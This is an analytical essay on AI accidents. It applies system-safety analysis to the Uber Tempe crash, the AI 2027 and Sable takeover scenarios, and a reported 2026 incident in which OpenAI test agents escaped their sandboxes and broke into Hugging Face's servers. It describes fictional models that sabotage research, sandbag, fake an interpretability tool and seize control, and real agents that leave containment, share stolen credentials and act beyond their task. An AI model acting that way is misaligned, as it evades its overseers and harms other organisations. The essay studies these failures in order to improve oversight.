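| Controller | Means of control | Feedback | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator | Vehicle safety standards | Voluntary safety reports, which it did not evaluate | It set no standards for automated driving systems. |
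| State of Arizona | Permission to test on public roads | No reports required if a person was in the car | It reviewed nothing beforehand and suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. |
| Uber's managers | Staffing, training and discipline | Videos of operators, rarely watched | They removed the second operator and did not find out that the remaining one used her phone. |
| Uber's engineers | Design of the software | Recordings from a fleet that had driven the route about 50,000 times | They made no provision for jaywalkers, delayed emergency braking and did not fully replace Volvo's system. |
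| Operator | Steering and brakes | A clear view of the road, but no alarm until the last moment | She was not looking and reacted too late. |
| Driving software | Steering, throttle and limited braking | Radar, laser sensors and cameras | It predicted Herzberg's path wrongly and did not brake in time. |

The table shows that almost everyone relied on the operator. The engineers could justify delaying the brakes because she was there to take over. Arizona required no safety statement from Uber because a person was in the car. Yet, as the NTSB notes, research has consistently found that people are very bad at watching an automated system for failures. Uber had removed the colleague who might have noticed the danger or told her to put the phone away. A chain-of-events account would include her inattention, but could easily miss how many other people's decisions depended on her attention.

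The NTSB examined Uber, Arizona and the federal regulator in detail but still named the operator's lapse as the probable cause, which is an example of causal selection. The NTSB does not assign blame, but Kroll and colleagues note that prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. They see her as what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### The "concrete problems" in real cases

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, used the Tempe crash to test the research programme of Amodei and colleagues. They took three of the safety problems it defines, found real cases that fitted the definitions, and looked for what the definitions left out.

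The Tempe crash was one of their two cases of "safe exploration", the problem of keeping a system from doing harm while it learns. The other was a crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, in which a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the lorry's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB found that the car could not recognise a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods.

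Raji and Dobbe argue that both companies were effectively testing unfinished products on public roads, so software errors were to be expected and safety depended on the safeguards. Each company had a safeguard that failed because of how people behaved. Uber could review its operators' behaviour but rarely did. The Tesla driver could override the system at any moment, a property some safety researchers call "safe interruptibility", but he did not do so.

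They mistakenly write that the NTSB declared Uber's inadequate safety culture to be the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the distracted operator as the cause and used the safety culture to explain the contributing factors. The mistake matters because they conclude that the reported causes of such cases are hardly ever technical malfunctions and usually lie in how people and systems interact. A distracted operator is not a technical malfunction either, but naming her puts much less emphasis on the company.

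Raji and Dobbe illustrate "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising a system when proper checks take too much time or money to do often, with a cancer-treatment adviser based on IBM's Watson. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Raji and Dobbe say privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson learned from medical guidelines and journal articles instead. They also say that doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines when regulators approved a promising drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but Watson did not change its predictions. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on real patients, and the project closed.

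The dates in this account conflict, because Raji and Dobbe present the closure as a result of the drug's 2018 breakthrough but cite a 2017 article for the closure. The case is also a product failure rather than an accident, since no doctor used the tool on patients. It does show that a system can learn from a poor substitute for the information its users need, a problem Amodei and colleagues had already discussed.

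The third problem is avoiding negative side effects. One of the examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations, which led to a lawsuit over the exposure of customers' viewing records. The harm came from a decision about data, not from an action by the recommendation system. The criticism works well here because side effects are usually described as results of what an agent does in its environment.

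A few hand-picked cases can show that a definition leaves something out, but not how often the omission matters. To support their claim about what "hardly ever" happens, Raji and Dobbe would need a sample chosen by a fixed rule, such as every fatal crash involving automated driving in a given period. They present the paper as an initial investigation. The Tempe case also gives some support for technical work. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and did not hit Herzberg. Although Uber ran the simulation itself, the result suggests that better software would have prevented the crash even with a distracted operator. None of these cases involves a system that was trying to get round its supervisors.

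### Lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues use a wider range of cases. Their title adapts Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies things. They argue that an excellent score does not make a system safe, and that AI developers are repeating six mistakes from earlier disasters:

- Organisations underestimate risk. Some engineers knew that cold could make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail, but their knowledge did not stop the launch.
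- Incentives push safety aside. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence for using it on the 737 MAX, where it worked differently.
- People rush. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test late into the night so that nearby factories could meet production quotas, and the late shift did not recognise the danger.
- Bad news disappears. When a test showed that rising interest rates threatened Silicon Valley Bank, the bank changed the assumptions in its risk model.
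- Engineers infer that a system is safe because its parts are.
- Designers leave the hard decisions to operators, as in Tempe, and the operators get the blame.

They see equivalents in AI companies that treat benchmark scores as proof of safety, reward staff for releases, or give safety reviewers no power to stop them. They also warn that a company cannot install a safety culture. For example, an official critic will make little difference without information, protection or influence.

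Kroll and colleagues' most encouraging example comes from large internet companies, where teams often have an "error budget", an agreed amount of downtime. If a service exceeds it, new features have to wait, and an executive who overrides the rule has to explain why afterwards. This is good evidence that a company can keep itself from rushing. But outages directly cost the company money, whereas the harm from an unsafe AI might fall mostly on other people. Kroll and colleagues accept that outside regulation is necessary where safety conflicts with a company's interests.

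Most of their cases are known failures, so the cases don't show how many organisations rushed or hid bad news without a disaster. They also dismiss catastrophe scenarios and reject the question of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, particularly where it distracts from how components interact in real systems. Their lessons could still apply to a company building a dangerous agent, but they do not make that argument.

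Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP but say it is not yet clear how well it will work for AI. The methods may need to change because a model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas engineers normally specify what a system should do and can trace a constraint to a particular part of the design. They also ask whether describing social and ethical harms in engineering terms would leave out much of what people care about, and worry that a very detailed analysis could give false confidence, because it is valid only within the boundary the analysts drew. Some researchers have nevertheless begun to apply STPA, the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, to loss of control.

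### Where does the analysis stop?

Drawing that boundary is difficult because every controller has something above or beside it. In Tempe, the central reservation had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians not to cross there, so the analysis could include the city's landscaping. Herzberg had no home address, and her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, so it could also include housing policy and drug treatment. An explanation that includes everything gives little guidance on what to do.

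Dobbe suggests drawing a system's boundary around the conditions its designers can at least partly control, and assigning responsibility for the rest to other institutions. The NTSB did something similar when it addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state vehicle authorities, all of which could change how companies test automated cars.

This rule is sensible for choosing remedies, but it makes the boundary depend on who does the analysis. An engineer at Uber might stop at the software and the operator, while a legislator would include the regulator. An AI company analysing its own model may leave out its investors and lobbying, which the critics would want to include. STAMP also does not rank the failures it finds. Ranking them requires evidence such as the tests of Volvo's brakes.

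### Does hindsight make every organisation look negligent?

After a fatal crash, investigators know which of a company's many decisions mattered. The new tablet had made the second job easier when Uber decided to put one person in each car, a decision that looks reckless now. Dobbe warns that hindsight leads people to ask what an operator did wrong instead of what made sense in her situation. Managers' decisions should also be judged by what made sense in their situation.

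Some of the evidence about Uber's culture is open to this objection. The NTSB criticised the company for neglecting its own drug-testing policy and for having no programme to manage fatigue, but found that neither drugs nor fatigue had affected the operator. Investigators could probably find a neglected policy at almost any large company.

The objection is weaker where Uber already knew about the danger. Its training used motorised dummies to simulate jaywalking pedestrians, and its operators encountered real jaywalkers on the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. An industry body had published guidance on training and supervising test operators in 2015, and the NTSB had identified overreliance on automation in its 2017 report on the Tesla crash. The risk that a lone operator might look at a phone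 was therefore known before the Tempe crash.

Other evidence available to Uber's managers was reassuring. The stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in the previous ten years. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving the company's test cars in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. A manager who looked only at that record could reasonably have thought the programme was going well. But it showed little about whether operators were watching the road, and videos that would have shown this were available. The failure to watch those videos is therefore the criticism of Uber that depends least on hindsight.

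Researchers could also test the criticism by comparing Uber with similar companies. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators in each car. This suggests that a second operator was affordable, but it does not show that companies with one operator had more crashes. Testing that would require staffing and crash records from many companies, including those that never had a fatal accident.

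## Which causes do catastrophe scenarios leave out?

The NTSB could find out from records how many people Uber put in each test car. But a catastrophe scenario contains only the causes its authors wrote into it, so readers can test the critics' complaint by checking which causes are there. Two scenarios from 2025 suit this test because each describes step by step how a misaligned AI escapes human control.

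### Two stories of takeover

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company racing against DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one. OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is misaligned. It secretly sabotages some of the research that might expose it and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

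OpenBrain's safety researchers become suspicious and write a memo. Someone leaks it to the *New York Times*, and a new Oversight Committee votes on whether to keep using the model. The story then has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it. Its successor, Agent-5, wins the trust of the US government and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two AIs design another AI together, which kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, and a small committee controls superhuman AI.

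The other story is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes its main plot points. A fictional company, Galvanic, uses a new method to train a model called Sable, then runs it on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematical problems. Galvanic has half a dozen techniques to keep its models from escaping, all tested on earlier models. But Sable's way of thinking changes so much that the technique meant to raise an alarm fails to do so.

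Sable then solves a few of the problems while thinking in a way that the next round of training will reinforce. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic to replace a smaller version of the model with one that suits Sable better. Sable also builds a specialised biomedical system, and the story goes on to a global pandemic and human extinction.

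### Nine causes to look for

Critics have no agreed checklist, but their objections point to nine features of a catastrophe that a story about one AI could hide. A story narrates a feature if a character makes a choice about it and the plot follows the consequences. If the text only mentions the feature as a given, it is background.

A catastrophe of this kind can happen only if people decide to build the system and to compete with others who are building one. Competition also leaves less time for every later decision. OpenBrain's small lead over DeepCent is the main argument against pausing in September and October 2027. In November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Yet the story shows only China deciding to enter the race, when its General Secretary, who had distrusted software companies, changes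 his mind. OpenBrain's leaders already want to win when the story begins.

Training incentives and deadlines matter because people choose what training rewards, and those rewards affect what a model pursues. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) lists some of these choices, such as who rates a model's answers, how to settle disagreements between raters, and which risks to address first. Sarkar and Faik argue that AI researchers usually focus on the individual agent, and so explain little about how organisations make such choices.

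*AI 2027* partly fits that description. It clearly explains that Agent-4 is dishonest because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and only a small part concerned honesty. An appendix suggests spending 40 per cent of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1 per cent, but the story never shows anyone choosing 1 per cent. The story treats deadlines similarly. OpenBrain gives outside evaluators a smaller model, Agent-3-mini, a week before its public release. They find that it could help amateurs design a bioweapon. OpenBrain still releases it, but the story doesn't show anyone making that decision.

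A warning gives people a chance to stop, so the decision to overrule it is a necessary condition of the disaster that follows. Many people see the warnings in *AI 2027*, but in the Sable story no alarm goes off, so a manager has nothing to overrule. The two stories differ on how a takeover would happen, and critics cannot fairly count the lack of an overruled warning in the Sable story as an omission.

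A model can do harm only through the systems it can access. By September 2027, Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so the system under suspicion is guarding the computers it runs on. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this "a natural choice", given Agent-4's hacking skill and the threat of Chinese spies, but do not say who made it. They say more about later decisions to extend access. In November, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy with the committee's enthusiastic support, and the following year military leaders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Sable gets much of its access by breaking into systems, although Galvanic supplied the 200,000 processors.

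Overseers need time to study a dangerous system and the authority to stop it. In the scenario "AI 2027", OpenBrain's secret project has 200 company staff in January 2027, of whom 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment, according to a footnote.

Secrecy matters because regulators, customers and rivals cannot respond to a danger they have not heard about. *AI 2027* depicts this very well. When the fictional company OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department requires security clearances, some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain has also promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deploying them, but it defined deployment as use outside the company, so the British know nothing about its most powerful models.

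A government that relies on a system for everything will find it hard to switch that system off. At the end of 2027 in the race ending, people could probably still "pull the plug" on Agent-5, but nearly all the officials with access to it talk to it for hours every day.

Law and the state can forbid a system, require inspections or make a company pay for harm. *AI 2027* gives the White House a major role and other institutions much less space. Rival companies ask for regulation in July 2027, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. Yudkowsky and Soares take up the subject after their story. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, on the book's website, they say Part III deals with humanity's lack of preparation. They also suggest that governments could make DNA-synthesis laboratories check that they are not producing anything known to be dangerous.

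The last feature is who gains and who is harmed. As Carlsmith noted, people who profit from a project and expect others to be harmed if it fails have a reason to continue. In the scenario's July 2027, 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 per cent disapprove, but they have no direct say in what it does. In the slowdown ending, billionaires become trillionaires and the committee holds the real power. One of the scenario's authors told Lawfare that the committee has this power because it chooses the AIs' goals. In the race ending, early investors are trillionaires for about a year before everyone dies.

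The table classifies both stories. The Sable column relies on the passages that AI in Context quotes and on the authors' online answers. A dash means that neither source covers the feature, though the book itself may well cover it.

| Feature | *AI 2027* | The Sable story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision to build and compete | Narrated for China. Background for OpenBrain, which wants to "win the twin arms races". | Background. Galvanic uses a method that "nobody has ever used before". |
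| Training incentives and deadlines | Narrated as a cause of Agent-4's goals. Background as a company's choice. | Narrated as something Sable exploits. Deadlines: – |
| Warnings overruled | Narrated. After the vote, the company ignores a "giant pile of urgent memos". | No warning to overrule. The alarm "fails to fire". |
| Access and permissions | Background for Agent-4's control of cybersecurity. Narrated for Agent-5's autonomy. | Narrated as a break-in by copies of Sable. |
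| Staffing and authority of overseers | Background until the slowdown ending. Security staff are "mostly blocked" from slowing research. | Background. Galvanic is "diligent" about preventing escapes. |
| Secrecy and reporting | Narrated, from the secret project to the leak. | Narrated for Sable's secrets. Galvanic's: – |
| Dependence of customers and infrastructure | Narrated. Losing Agent-5 would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend. | – |
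| Law and the state | Narrated for the White House. Background for Congress and the courts, which are "too slow, too divided". | Taken up in Part III of the book. |
| Who gains and who is harmed | Narrated, mostly in the slowdown ending. | Harm narrated: everyone dies. Gains: – |

### Choices that nobody makes

*AI 2027* mentions almost everything the critics ask for, including institutions. But it often treats an institutional choice as a fixed background to what the model does, rather than as a decision that someone in the story could have made differently.

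Some choices pass this test. In February 2027, a White House staffer writes a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. The President listens to advisers from the tech industry, who say that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he settles for extra security requirements, which come too late to stop China from stealing Agent-2. The President has real alternatives, and readers can see who influenced his decision and what it led to.

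The shortage of alignment researchers, by contrast, is just part of the setting in which Agent-4 acts in the race ending. The secret project has 10 of them in January 2027 and still about 10 in October. Over roughly the same months, OpenBrain's models go from tripling the pace of its research to multiplying it by about 50. Nobody considers hiring more alignment researchers until the slowdown ending. The experts were available all along, since OpenBrain then quickly vets several dozen from outside, which gives it about five times as much expertise as before, and they help catch Agent-4 lying about its research.

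Someone who reads only the story's race ending may remember a machine that lied to its makers. They would have to read the footnotes to learn that about 10 people, helped by an older model, were responsible for checking on 300,000 copies of it.

A scenario can reasonably hold some choices fixed, since no story can explore every alternative. A forecaster who expects Congress to act too slowly should say so. But holding a choice fixed is a prediction, and it needs evidence like any other. Kokotajlo and colleagues published long supplements on computing power, timelines, AI goals and security, but they justified ignoring Congress and the courts in a few lines of a footnote.

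### The vote on Agent-4

The Oversight Committee's vote is the hardest passage to reconcile with the critique because the whole plot depends on it. The safety researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. In their tests, the model did better on some alignment tasks when they added random noise to it, as if it had been deliberately underperforming. Probes of its internal activity also suggested that it was thinking about deception and takeover when it had no reason to, although such probes sometimes give false alarms.

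Opponents of a pause answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The CEO, pretending to be neutral, proposes extra safety training and better monitoring so work can continue at almost full speed.

The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 has the same goals and abilities in both, so humanity's survival depends on a human decision that two of the ten members could reverse by changing their votes.

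However, only the vote changes at this point. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the decision to slow down by citing public pressure and the committee members' own fears, but give no reason for the opposite result. In either case, the committee consists of company leaders and government officials, and its authority comes from an amended Defense Department contract, not from a law. The researchers who raised the alarm brief the committee but have no vote in the story.

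The burden of proof also stays the same. Since April, OpenBrain has expected anyone who is worried to prove their case, so inconclusive evidence favours continuing. If the rule had required the company to show that Agent-4 was safe, the same evidence would have been enough to stop it, even if nobody had changed their mind. A system-safety analyst would want to know who set that rule, which goes unquestioned in both endings.

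The vote also doesn't save anyone by itself. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they can no longer coordinate their lies. The researchers then question the copies separately, catch them contradicting each other, and eventually find a training method that works. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions.

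They also think it "very plausible" that nobody would have caught Agent-4. In that case there would have been no memo and no vote, and the human causes of the disaster would be the earlier choices about training, staffing and access. The story mostly treats those choices as background, though they would matter even more if the deception had succeeded.

After the vote in the race ending, the model becomes a more important cause. Agent-5 ensures that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop. It even builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but falsely reports that they are harmless. In STAMP's terms, the committee can still act but has lost its feedback. Blaming only the committee would leave out that Agent-5 corrupted this feedback. But the committee had let Agent-4 keep working, and Agent-4 then built Agent-5.

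The scenario shows that its authors think a human decision could matter a great deal, and that they expect the opportunity to be short. They describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could still have kept control. The scenario isn't evidence about what a real committee could achieve, since the authors decided what would follow from each vote.

### A map of failures instead of a story

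*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), a failure-mode analysis, distinguishes four ways a catastrophe could begin: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. The AI drives the first and enables the second, which may involve a system that works exactly as intended. The last two are sociotechnical, because they may depend more on incentives and deployment decisions than on the model's goals. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a single "rogue AI" story cannot represent all four.

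A single story can nevertheless include all of these causes. *AI 2027* is mainly about misalignment, but competition drives the plot and OpenBrain's organisation fails repeatedly. It also includes a route to disaster through harmful use, in which the AIs would be doing what they were told. In the slowdown ending, some of the people in charge fantasise about making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves, and an appendix describes how such a plan could end in a dictatorship.

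Sienicki and Sienicki also divide the route from a dangerous process to an existential outcome into steps. The process must cause serious real-world effects, those effects must spread, attempts to intervene must fail, and then preservation or recovery must fail. Each step needs its own explanation, and evidence for one does not establish the next. They treat permanent disempowerment separately because it could happen without a sudden disaster, if people gradually handed over authority and lost every realistic way of getting it back.

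Looking for each step separately exposes a gap in *AI 2027*. In August 2027, the government and OpenBrain agree to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected". In September, researchers find a lot of suspicious evidence, but the shutdown system plays no part in what follows. *AI 2027* does not say whether anyone built it, who could have used it or why they did not. An accident investigator would ask about this early, but a reader following Agent-4's plans could easily miss it.

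The paper expresses the general problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the AI capabilities that have serious consequences. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt those capabilities. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. Sienicki and Sienicki say the formula is only a way of organising questions, because neither quantity has an agreed unit and a widening gap does not prove that control has failed.

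Still, it is a useful way to describe the race ending, where almost all the change is in C_AI. OpenBrain's models improve every few months, while the number of people checking them hardly changes. Writing control as a second variable is a reminder that a company could also narrow the gap by hiring, waiting or giving its safety staff more power.

This approach has the opposite weakness to a scenario, because it gives "organisational failure" its own category but does not describe the deadlines or rivals that people in an organisation face. It also gives no probabilities, so a government cannot use it to decide which route to worry about most.

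### Why the authors simplify

Both scenarios' writers have defended their choices. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, describes a trade-off between detail and plausibility. A vague claim is more likely to be true, but he says working through a specific story is useful even if that story is unlikely. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that being specific forced them to think harder than people do in more abstract discussions.

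AI 2027 makes several simplifications. It uses an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. It describes Agent-4's copies as one character because they have fewer factions than any human organisation. It specifies a particular kind of Defense Department contract to be concrete, though its writers say they were "not at all confident" that this kind was the likeliest. They also stress that the scenario is a forecast, and that they would not recommend many of the decisions in either ending.

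These are good reasons to pick one path and describe it in detail, but they do not explain why some parts get so much more detail than others. According to a calculation in one appendix, spies could steal Agent-2 in 25 pieces of about 100 gigabytes, each taking less than five minutes to leave the building. Some of the 23 appendices concern institutions, including those on treaties and power grabs, but none is devoted to why OpenBrain's safety staff had so little authority.

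Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" story from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which might have led to superintelligence almost at once. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, notes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the book presents its story as just one example of how disaster might happen.

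*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* says that Galvanic could have used fewer processors, or waited until alignment was a mature science, even if that took many years. A sufficiently worried company would have shut Sable down when it saw the warning signs. It might then have tried three more clever plans and given up when the warning signs persisted. On this view, the danger comes from companies that keep trying new ideas until the warnings stop, since the last idea may have stopped the warnings without fixing the problem. OpenBrain does something similar in the race ending, when a few quick fixes "make the warning signs go away". Both scenarios therefore attribute the catastrophe to a habit of organisations as well as a property of models.

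Yudkowsky and Soares have a principled reason to keep Galvanic in the background. As their book's title suggests, they think the result would be much the same whichever company built such a system, so the human decision that matters most to them is whether to build it at all. Describing Galvanic's staffing or board would suggest that a better-run company could have gone ahead safely. The critics would want those details because they think better management could make a difference. Adding more characters to the story would not settle this disagreement about what would prevent a catastrophe.

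Retelling a scenario can simplify it further. 80,000 Hours' 40-minute video about the book, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, changes the Sable story. The accompanying document by AI in Context lists eight important changes, made mostly to save time or to make Sable more like current models. All eight concern how Sable thinks, learns or uses other versions of itself, rather than how Galvanic makes decisions. This is weak evidence because the list is incomplete, but it fits the critics' suspicion that people pay most attention to the machine.

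Kokotajlo and colleagues invite readers to write their own versions, starting wherever they think the story first goes wrong. Critics could start before the vote and have OpenBrain refuse to let Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, or have it hire the extra alignment researchers in January 2027, nine months before the memo.

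## What did the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face show?

In July 2026, OpenAI faced some of the decisions that a fictional company faces in *AI 2027*. It was testing how well its models could hack when some of them broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. Critics of the agent-centred account cite the case because OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks, while safety researchers cite it because hundreds of agents worked together on an attack that many of them recognised was outside their task.

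Most of the evidence comes from two reports of 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, point out that nearly everything else the public knows comes from a blog post by Hugging Face and a conference talk by OpenAI's security researchers. The public therefore has little evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and decided beyond OpenAI's own account.

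### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent (one run of a model on that task) some software with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the hack worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's products also have standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions, but the agents in this test had neither.

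Many of the tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of them have not been solved by any model. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. The creators included impossible tasks by accident, since it is often hard to tell in advance whether a weakness can be exploited.

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest were runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

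The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to cut them off from the internet and each other. But they all installed software from the same internal package service, which could fetch files from outside. Agents learned to use this service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet.

### From the first note to the last shutdown

The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report. A dash means that the report describes nothing relevant for that entry.

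| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8–13 May | In training runs, agents that needed missing files tried to get through the package service to the internet, and left notes there asking other agents for help. | – |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service. Others wrote to Hugging Face using login tokens that people had left exposed online. | Around this time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. |
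| 26 June | Agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. | – |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network. | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed the service. | Responders discovered that agents had administrator rights and took the service offline. |
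| 6–7 July | – | OpenAI started a rebuilt service with some fixes, reported the flaw to the software's developer and resumed the hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet through a different flaw and started a new message board. | – |
| 10–13 July | Agents found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, shared them and broke into the company's servers. | – |
| 16–17 July | – | After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about OpenAI's own data. |
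| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37. |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, told Hugging Face, blocked the test and informed the public. |
| 23–29 July | – | OpenAI shut down the research model and related versions, the last of them on 29 July. |

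The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

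Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did and locked the agents out on 13 July. According to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*, Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. It tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it used an open model on its own machines. OpenAI had switched off the attacking agents' filters for the test.

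Nguyen and colleagues call the period from 26 May to 29 July a "64-day sequence of operational failures". Their dates match OpenAI's, but two details make the company look worse than the evidence does. First, they report under 27 June that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Those figures come from Wijk and colleagues and describe activity from 8 to 13 July, on a board that agents created after OpenAI had rebuilt the package service, so the staff who let the test continue in June could not have seen it.

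Second, the 64-day count runs until OpenAI shut down one little-used version of the model. Nguyen and colleagues leave out that responders had begun stopping ExploitGym itself on 19 July, about five and a half hours after that day's alert. Ending the count on that date gives 54 days, which is still a long time.

On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. Yet when OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or see why the messages mattered. This is the most damaging part of the timeline for OpenAI. In STAMP's terms, the people controlling the test lacked feedback that others in the same company already had. OpenAI's report does not say who approved the restart or what they considered.

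### The case against the company

In a Princeton University report, Nguyen and colleagues argue that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" hide failures of this kind. They use "AI model hazards" to mean conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. (Leveson uses "hazard" differently.) They want investigators, including those running several official inquiries, to start with the design of the test environment and management's decisions. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If that was why it fired them, the firings would discourage other staff from reporting bad news.

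They also say there is no evidence that the agents were beyond human control. This is partly right, since neither report describes agents resisting when responders shut the test down. But OpenAI had more trouble confining the agents while they were running. After it closed the route they had used in June, the agents found another within two days.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made a similar argument in *The Hugging Face Hack Wasn't What It Was Cracked Up to Be*. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026), a summary on a conservative news site, says that OpenAI's engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness and chose not to intervene. This is a fair description of 27 June but misleading about the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI took the package service offline on 5 July and, by its own account, did not discover its agents'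 role in the break-in until a week after the attack ended.

Townhall also describes the 1,200 agents as one model run 1,200 times, which is roughly right, since nearly all were runs of the same research model. That does not make the attack less worrying, because the runs shared their discoveries and divided up the work even though they had different tasks and were supposed to be isolated. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is also one model run many times.

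Other commentators emphasise how loosely OpenAI confined the agents. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, the security expert Junade Ali correctly says that OpenAI's agent had "indirect access to the internet". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further, arguing that the agents were not really "cheating" or "hacking" because nobody had properly restricted them. But OpenAI's poor restrictions did not give its agents permission to enter another company's servers. The agents' own reasoning also counts against Higgins's argument.

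### Inside the message board

Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from 7 July, and about 1,200 of them used the board. About 700 took part in the attack.

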